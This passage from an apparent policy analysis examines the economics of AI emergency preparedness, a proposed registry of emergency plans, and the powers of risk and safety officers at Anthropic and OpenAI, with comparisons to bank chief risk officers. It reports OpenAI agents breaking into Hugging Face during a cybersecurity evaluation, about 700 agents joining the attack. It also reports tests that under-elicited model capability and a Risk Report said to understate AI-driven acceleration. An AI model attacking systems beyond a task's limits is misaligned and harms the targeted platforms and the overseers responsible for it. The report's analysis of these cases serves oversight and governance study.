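A safety forum could help here even without the power to punish anyone. Members could watch one another's drills, or let an auditor confirm that the night staff exist. If this raised each developer's confidence in the others from 50% to 80%, signing and spending would become better than staying out, even though the costs and benefits had not changed.

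Developers would still be tempted to cheat. A developer that signs the pact and secretly spends nothing gets 3 if the others perform and 0 if they don't, for an average of 3*p*. That is 2 more than it would get by spending honestly, whatever the value of *p*, so greater trust in the others does not reduce the temptation. A penalty above 2 would remove it if the forum caught every cheat, but the penalty would have to be above 4 if the forum caught only half of them.

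If a forum's members exchange valuable warnings about new attacks, they can penalize a company that breaks its promise by withholding those warnings instead of fining it. They could also spend in small stages and stop when a member misses a payment. Both methods depend on good verification, and excluding a company makes it harder to reach in an emergency.

The example assumes that a developer keeps only a quarter of the benefit it creates. That seems reasonable for joint exercises with electricity companies, but a developer that can switch off its own model quickly also protects itself from lawsuits and bad publicity. If its own benefit were above 3, it would pay for this without any pact. Companies are therefore likely to underinvest most in preparations that involve outsiders. The example also leaves out the public, who have the most to gain. Even with perfect cooperation, the four companies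 would spend too little if they counted only the benefits to themselves.

Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. That promise concerned prevention, but a company could drop standby capacity for a similar reason if its rivals don't pay for it.

### An experiment with an uncertain threshold

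Mengesha supports his argument with a laboratory game about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody would go home in debt.

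The game had five versions, and ten groups played each. In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. The average threshold was always 150. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The others could see the pledges, but nobody had to keep them.

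Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would break down once the range reached a certain width. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. If the others have given enough to bring the total into a range 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range 20 chips wide, it lowers the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish student keeps the euro. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

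The group would benefit from cooperating in every version. Even with a range of 100 to 200, each student would end up with €14 more if everyone gave all 20 chips than if no one gave any.

| Threshold (chips) | What happened in the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
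| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | One made the loss 7% less likely | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between widths of 10 and 20 chips. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment, had found that players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but struggled to when they didn't know where the threshold was.

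Mengesha argues that people invest less when they can't tell how others will respond, and infers that AI companies should show each other their plans. The experiment supports only part of this. With a narrow range, a student who trusts the others has good reason to contribute, so reassurance can help. With a wide range, the last chips aren't worth buying even for a student who is certain that everyone else will contribute. The students could already see one another's pledges, and with the widest range fewer than one in five kept them. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that large uncertainty calls for enforcement, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

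Frontier developers are probably closer to the wide-range groups, because nobody knows what combination of capability and weak safeguards would lead to a catastrophe. Better tests might narrow the range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* treats early warning signals as a possible remedy for the same problem in climate policy. Barrett and Dannenberg are more cautious because such signals can be wrong or come too late.

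The experiment also differs from the situation of AI companies in other ways. The students were anonymous, had equal amounts of money and played only once for real, after five practice rounds. A handful of developers deal with each other for years and can retaliate against a company that breaks its word, which should make cooperation easier. But they are competitors, and one may win customers when another pauses, whereas no student profited from another's caution. The chips were for preventing a catastrophe, while standby capacity mostly reduces the damage afterwards, and a little of it may help even if the total falls short of any threshold. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that voluntary pledges will be enough, but it is not a basis for predicting how much AI companies would spend.

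### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha calls his proposed registry of emergency plans the Scenario Response Registry. It would work in five steps.

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses the emergencies to plan for and sets the standards for judging plans. A public authority runs the registry and maintains the library of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file if-then plans. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has committed. All plans are in a standard format and carry a date and time.
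3. The registry's staff compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. They also score the plans and test them against difficult conditions.
4. Good plans earn rewards, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or the right to bid for government contracts. Organisations may have to post a bond or take out insurance, and they lose the money if their own trigger is met and they fail to act. Low scores can lead to more audits and higher capital requirements.
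5. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

In the earlier case, thieves copy a model, run it on rented servers and attack an electricity grid. The developer might file a plan to ask the cloud company to shut off the servers within an hour. The cloud company might state in its plan that it needs a court order before it disconnects a paying customer. The grid operator might plan to isolate its control systems as soon as it gets a warning, which neither of the others has promised to send. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but anyone who reads all three can see that the servers would stay on and the grid operator would hear nothing. The cloud company could then arrange a faster legal procedure, and the developer could add the grid operator to its contact list.

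Detailed emergency plans would also be useful to attackers, so Mengesha would let many people see the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. Governments could probably share the scenarios with each other too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends a similar library and notes that allies could exchange it with little trouble over classification, because it would describe types of threat and contain no secret intelligence.

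The bond is meant to deter cheating. In the example with four developers, a company that defaulted saved 2, so a bond of 3 would make defaulting the worse choice if the registry always caught defaulters. But companies write their own triggers, and a developer that promises to act on "conclusive evidence of catastrophic misuse" may never have to act and would keep its bond. Reviewers would have to give such plans a low score, which requires staff who know the subject well enough to argue with the developer.

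Mengesha concedes that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the next emergency, or so numerous that nobody can prepare for them properly. Organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Participants could mistake filing a plan for being prepared and become overconfident. Companies might pressure the panel to leave out awkward threats, and officials might add threats to increase their own powers. Some important organisations may refuse to take part, and rival countries are unlikely to share much. He recommends regular reviews and a design that can change.

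The most serious objection is that nothing forces anyone to follow a plan. Mengesha accepts that no mechanism can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that starting with an imperfect registry is better than waiting for a perfect one, because organisations need time to learn how to work together. He gives the example of the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report disease outbreaks. Countries' real capacity still lags behind their formal commitments under those rules. He would begin with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises. A single country, two allies or a group of AI labs could start this, provided their procedures were compatible enough to connect later.

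This answers the objection for problems the participants want to solve. Neither the developer nor the cloud company in the example gains from a failed request to shut off the servers, so both have a reason to fix the mismatch once they discover it. But the small version that Mengesha would start with has no bonds, and a developer could file an excellent plan and then cut the night staff meant to carry it out. Regular exercises might reveal this, especially if some took place without notice on a Saturday night.

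## Risk and safety officers at AI companies since 2023

An unannounced drill can reveal that a developer has cut its night staff, but someone inside the company first has to argue against the cut. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each created a post with some of a chief risk officer's duties. The history of these posts is probably the closest thing to direct evidence of how such an officer fares at a frontier developer. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from the companies' own documents and from reporters who have seen internal memos.

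### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in September 2023, included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes this person responsible for carrying out the policy and lists six duties:

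- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

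Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in release decisions, which formally gives the officer more power than Campos and colleagues would give a chief risk officer. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, and they have the final say on whether the assessment is good enough and on any plans that follow from it.

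The executives then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect most of its directors. The directors therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger to what other companies' models already create.

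The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Its wording could mean that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto, or that the chief executive can go ahead alone, which would leave the officer with only an advisory role. It also has no rules on who the officer reports to, or on who appoints them, sets their pay or can dismiss them.

Both publicly known holders of the post are co-founders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish held it for about a year, and in October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed him. A co-founder with Kaplan's background can follow any technical argument, and colleagues would find him hard to ignore. But he is also the chief science officer, which puts him in both the first and second lines, so he would be approving the risks of research that he helps to lead. This makes him much less independent than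 the officer the proposals describe.

Anthropic has some protection against a weak or conflicted officer. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder to hide a bad argument from people who could recognise one.

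About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm would probably notice a missing signature, but it does not assess whether the officer was right to sign.

The company has disclosed some missed commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed four on the web page where it records changes to the policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
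- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which was arguably necessary.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times.
- The tests in one area could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four missed commitments posed minimal risk. The third deserves more attention than the others, because a test that draws out too little of a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The company disclosed that weakness in its internal report on the model and began tracking such gaps. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but the list came from its own review, and in three of the four cases the new policy relaxed or clarified the rule, or recorded why the company could not meet it. An officer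 responsible for both following the policy and proposing changes to it can respond to a missed commitment by improving compliance or by proposing a different rule.

### The end of the promise to pause

The officer's job changed considerably on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version dropped that commitment.

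Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Among other things, it plans to keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. It has moved much stronger protection of its models against theft by governments to its recommendations for the industry. It still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research. It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

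The company gave several reasons, including the collective action problem from the previous section and thresholds that had turned out to be vague. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time it was finished.

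A third problem, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. They also point out that the promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

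Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The new reports cover models that the company uses only internally and give its reasons for proceeding, which no other developer did in a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest that it could require board approval for any model above a certain capability level, which would add fairly little burden.

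The rewrite made it harder for the officer to stop a launch, because the decision now depends on judgment instead of a rule. Under the old policy, the officer could show that a required safeguard was missing, and the chief executive would have had to break a public promise to go ahead. Now the officer has to argue that a model's benefits don't justify its risks, against colleagues who may sincerely believe that falling behind would be worse for the world. The lack of rules on disagreement and dismissal therefore matters more than it did before February.

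Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened outside checks a little by letting the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which requires it to tell investors how it is governed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a board safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The company decides on releases case by case, after a specialist team has studied whether a model could help attackers break into computers. Sharma identifies the decision-makers from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

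An officer could therefore take a dispute to a board committee, but it is less clear whether the committee could stop a launch over the chief executive's objection. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, could not recall any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a question.

Ultimate control is divided between the trust and the seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is sceptical. He thinks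 the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

As a co-founder, Kaplan shares in the control of the company, so a chief executive could not easily push him aside. An officer hired from outside would have that protection only if the policy provided it. But a co-founder also has a very large personal stake in the company's success, which is one of the things separation is supposed to remove.

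Sharma adds a practical test, mostly missing from earlier proposals, of whether the company can afford to stop. He suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before a launch, including continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. It could clearly survive a delay of a few months, but each week it would be paying for machines that earned less than planned, and the risk officer would hear complaints about that.

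### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI set up a preparedness team in October 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks from its models, and chose MIT professor Aleksander Madry to lead it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company moved him in 2024 to a job on AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that he had stepped down, on the same day that OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

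OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, at a salary of around $550,000, and filled it in February 2026. The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that little time remained for the work ahead.

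Three people therefore held the post in less than two and a half years. OpenAI appears to have gone about ten months without a permanent head of preparedness, and it released GPT-5 during that time. Nothing suggests that the release went badly as a result, but the gap suggests that OpenAI didn't consider the post necessary for launching a major model. A bank that lost its chief risk officer would normally name at least an acting replacement immediately.

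The company may have been able to manage with the post empty because a committee does the formal review. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This is close to the separation between advising and deciding that Campos and colleagues recommend. The weakness is that the person who decides also answers to investors for growth, so the arrangement relies heavily on the board above him.

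### The July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI has a second senior safety post, the head of safety systems, whose team builds and tests safeguards. Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng in 2024. In July 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving, as Zeff reported in Wired. His departure followed a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article.

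OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The company had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024. An apparent successor called Mission Alignment lasted until February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Its former leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in the same week as Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports two more departures that summer: Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year.

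The departures had various causes. Weng left to help found a rival company, and John Schulman, who led alignment work, went to Anthropic. The Axios article also covers a change at the top of the revenue organisation. To conclude that OpenAI treats its safety staff unusually badly, one would need to know how fast its other senior people leave. Heidecke's two years were among the longer stays, so safety leaders have probably had little time to build the standing needed to delay a launch.

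### Should safety sit under research?

Chen defended the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and leaving less time before each release, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

This arrangement has strong advantages. Developers build many safeguards into a model during training, so a team that first sees the model two weeks before launch can do little except object. Researchers who work next to the people training a model also hear about odd results sooner, without having to ask for the logs. Schuett, too, would probably keep safety researchers in the first line.

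One argument for giving research and safety separate executives is that the two goals can conflict. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). An executive responsible for both research and safety settles such conflicts privately, and people higher up may never hear of them. Chen's reason for the merger was that shorter release cycles make close cooperation more useful, but they also increase the pressure on whoever has to ask for a delay.

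Both arguments can be right, because they are about different jobs. People building safeguards benefit from being close to research, while people checking whether the safeguards are good enough need some distance from it. OpenAI's merger would do little harm if a separate group with its own staff did the checking, and the Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness could in principle be that group. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that the company still had a head of preparedness after the change, but not whether he reports to Glaese. If he does, the research side has taken over checking the safeguards as well as building them.

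### The committee above OpenAI's officers

The strongest check on OpenAI comes from outside its management. When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. An agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. No officer at either company has such clear written authority to block a release.

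The committee is only partly independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board and the committee in September 2026, although he can attend the company's board meetings without voting.

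Christiano (2026) explains why he joined in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, and he is unusually blunt for a new director. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment answers the objection that directors know too little to challenge the researchers, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will tell the committee about a failed test early enough.

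### Other developers

Other frontier developers have mostly given this work to committees and existing executives. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a council that recommends safety measures for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks). This AGI Safety Council is led by Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, and works with a second council, whose chairs included the chief operating officer. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, whose remit covers much more than frontier models. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the judgment to senior decision-makers, and xAI's framework of the same year provides for a "risk owner", a first-line role, for each type of danger.

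The OpenAI Foundation also has a head of AI resilience, the closest title to chief resilience officer at any of these organisations. But the post belongs to the foundation, not the company that trains and releases the models, and it is separate from the job of keeping OpenAI's own staff ready to withdraw a model outside working hours.

The posts at Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in their formal power and in how long people have stayed.

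| Post or body | Answers to | Independence | Tenure | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not set in the policy | Weak on paper; Kaplan is also chief science officer | About a year for McCandlish; Kaplan from October 2024 | Approves jointly with the chief executive |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Unclear since July 2026 | Depends on the reporting line; current head came from a competitor | Three heads since 2023, with a gap of about ten months | Advice; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
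| OpenAI's head of safety systems | Vice president of research and safety | Part of the research organisation | Two years for Heidecke, then an interim head | Advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Foundation board | Partial; chair has no seat on the company's board | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Can halt a release |

None of the three officers has both the direct line to a board committee and the protection from dismissal by the chief executive that the earlier sections recommended. Anthropic's officer has the most authority, and OpenAI's committee has the most independence.

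### Four tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In November, California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

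The power to stop releases would have been of little use here, because the harm came from a test inside the company. The important decision was to run the evaluation under those conditions, so a risk officer could have helped only with authority over testing. OpenAI's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures, so it could have ordered tighter conditions if it had known about the danger. METR's findings concern how the agents behaved and don't establish whether Scandinaro, Heidecke or anyone else in a safety post had approved the set-up. The lawsuit may reveal that. The break-in happened in the same month as the reorganisation and Heidecke's departure, but the timing alone doesn't show that one contributed to the other.

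The second case concerns what safety staff may tell outsiders. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

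An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages, and the two accounts don't establish what part the head of preparedness or the safety committee played. The dispute does show why somebody should decide in advance what evaluators may see. A risk officer could keep a written list of permitted disclosures and rule quickly on doubtful cases, so that a researcher who followed the ruling would be safe. The officer could also make sure the board heard from staff before the company dismissed them in such a dispute. That would work only if the officer did not report to the managers on the other side.

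Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is much more clearly connected to the third case. METR criticised the company's August 2026 Risk Report for understating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

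The policy requires the chief executive and the officer to approve every Risk Report, so both were formally responsible for the August report. That doesn't mean the officer hid anything. Anthropic had already rewritten its definition of dramatic acceleration twice that year because the idea was so hard to define. The current version requires a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities overall, which is not quite what METR measured. But the episode fits the worry about combined roles, since a chief science officer who approves a report on the pace of research is judging his own department. Outsiders with access to internal data made the correction, but they could not publish most of the best evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

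Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If a later Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk, the policy requires at least one external review. The trust has to approve the reviewer.

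The last case looks like a success. On November 30 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such a delay had seemed unlikely because the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and a month before the announcement Mowshowitz had concluded from the share-offering documents that it would not slow down on its own. The delay was also modest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

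The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving development decisions, so the officer may well have had a part in this one. But Amodei announced it himself and wrote that no incident had prompted it. Any risk officer can easily support a delay that the chief executive wants, whatever the reporting line. The harder case would be an officer asking for a six-week delay when the chief executive wanted to start training right away.

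## Studies of chief risk officers in banks and insurers

Officers like Anthropic's have existed for only about three years, and there are too few of them to study statistically. Banks have had chief risk officers since at least the 1990s, including during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, so economists can compare outcomes across many banks. Their findings conflict. Banks with powerful risk officers tended to lose less in the crisis. But banks with risk officers also held more of some dangerous derivatives, and a law that forced large banks to appoint one did not measurably reduce their risk.

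### Why the post spread, and what US rules require

James Lam worked as a chief risk officer in the 1990s at companies such as Fidelity Investments, according to Banking Dive. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that 40% of the large US banks in its sample had such an officer in 1994 and that all of them did by 2008. The count is generous because it includes people such as chief credit officers if they had duties across the whole bank. Smaller banks were much slower to appoint one. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that only 49 of 372 US banks of all sizes had a risk officer among their top executives in 2006.

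Banks appointed many of their chief risk officers partly to satisfy regulators. After a series of corporate scandals, Congress passed laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required companies to manage risk better and address fraud. The sociologist Kim Pernell told Newswise that chief executives promoted their risk experts to show compliance.

The financial crisis led to more direct rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve used its powers under the act to require a chief risk officer at banks with at least $50 billion, starting in January 2015. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, list the main requirements:

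- The risk committee must be separate from other committees, have an independent director as its chair and meet at least quarterly.
- All its members must understand risk management, and at least one must be an expert with experience in it.
- The risk officer must have experience in evaluating a bank's risks.
- The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

Schuett recommends the same two reporting lines for AI companies. The post of chief risk officer is now "almost universal" in finance, according to Deloitte's *Global risk management survey*. Its effect is therefore harder to study, because hardly any large banks without one remain for comparison.

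### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose that on a bad day in the markets, cautious banks lose 2% of their value and aggressive banks lose 6%. If only the cautious banks hire risk officers, because they worry about risk, then banks with risk officers will lose 4 percentage points less than banks without them, even if the officers have no effect.

Reverse causation can produce the opposite error. If aggressive banks hire risk officers because they know their business is dangerous, the officers will seem to cause the extra losses.

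Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both patterns. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management, which suggests that some banks add controls when they need them. But banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than others over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. Those banks seem to have had a lasting preference for risk that affected both their investments and their choice of controls.

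Researchers cannot observe the same bank in the same year both with and without a risk officer, so they compare a bank with itself over time or look for banks that were required to appoint one.

### Powerful officers and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. It combines six measures:

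- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one

They then looked at tail risk, which they define as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the whole sample.

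Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the step from an average bank to one in the top sixth, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk and a 41.6% gain in annual share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of the crisis-year effects, partly because these simple comparisons can't account for hidden differences between banks.

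Their analysis of 1995 to 2010 is more convincing because it compares each bank with itself over time. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's index was followed by a 13.2% fall in its tail risk the next year. For a typical bank, a fall of that size would mean the average loss on a very bad day dropped from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Without the comparison within banks, the estimated fall in tail risk was 5.4%.

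This method controls for anything about a bank that never changes, such as a long-standing culture of caution, but not for a new chief executive who changes the culture. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* used the same index and found that the index fell when a chief executive with a taste for luxury replaced one without. Such a chief executive might weaken the risk department and make riskier investments at the same time, which would make the weak department look like the cause of the losses.

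Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by using changes in risk management at similar banks to predict the changes at each bank. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, but conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

Pay may help make a risk officer effective. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the total pay for top executives. High pay could give an officer more influence, or it could show that the chief executive already valued the officer's advice. Neither study tests whether it matters what the officer's bonus depends on.

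Research on insurers is also encouraging, but it measures the effect of a whole risk management programme, not of a chief risk officer alone. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, found that US insurers that managed their risks together were worth roughly 20% more, relative to their assets, than those that did not. They identified these insurers partly by searching public records for mentions of a chief risk officer. The difference in value may also exist because successful insurers are better able to afford such a programme.

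Investors don't seem to consider the appointment itself very important. Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008) examined 120 announcements, made between 1992 and 2003, that a company had appointed a senior executive to oversee risk management. On average, share prices showed no significant reaction over two days. Investors may have already expected the appointments, and they would have had little reason to reward a company for protecting outsiders.

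### Who the officer reports to

Aebi and colleagues found more detail on the risk officer's reporting line for 85 of the larger banks in their sample. The officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. At the time, many banks had only a head of risk who reported to the finance chief.

The 85 banks lost about 26% of their share value on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Having a risk officer among the top executives made no detectable difference.

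This is the most direct statistical support for giving a risk officer access to the board, but it depends on 13 banks. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and of almost zero to 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive. The result held in several checks, including one that accounted for the banks' performance in the 1998 crisis. But a board that insists on hearing from its risk officer probably pays attention to risk in other ways too, and Aebi and colleagues had no good way to separate these influences.

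The study also has no separate estimate for officers who report to both, as US rules now require.

Aebi and colleagues found a similar difference between having a board risk committee and having one that met often. Having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each additional meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average was about four. A committee that rarely meets could hardly deal with a disputed launch within a few days.

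They also warn that a strong risk officer may cost a bank money in good years, when competitors earn more by taking more risk. An AI developer would face the same problem whenever a rival released a model first.

### When an expert makes a company bolder

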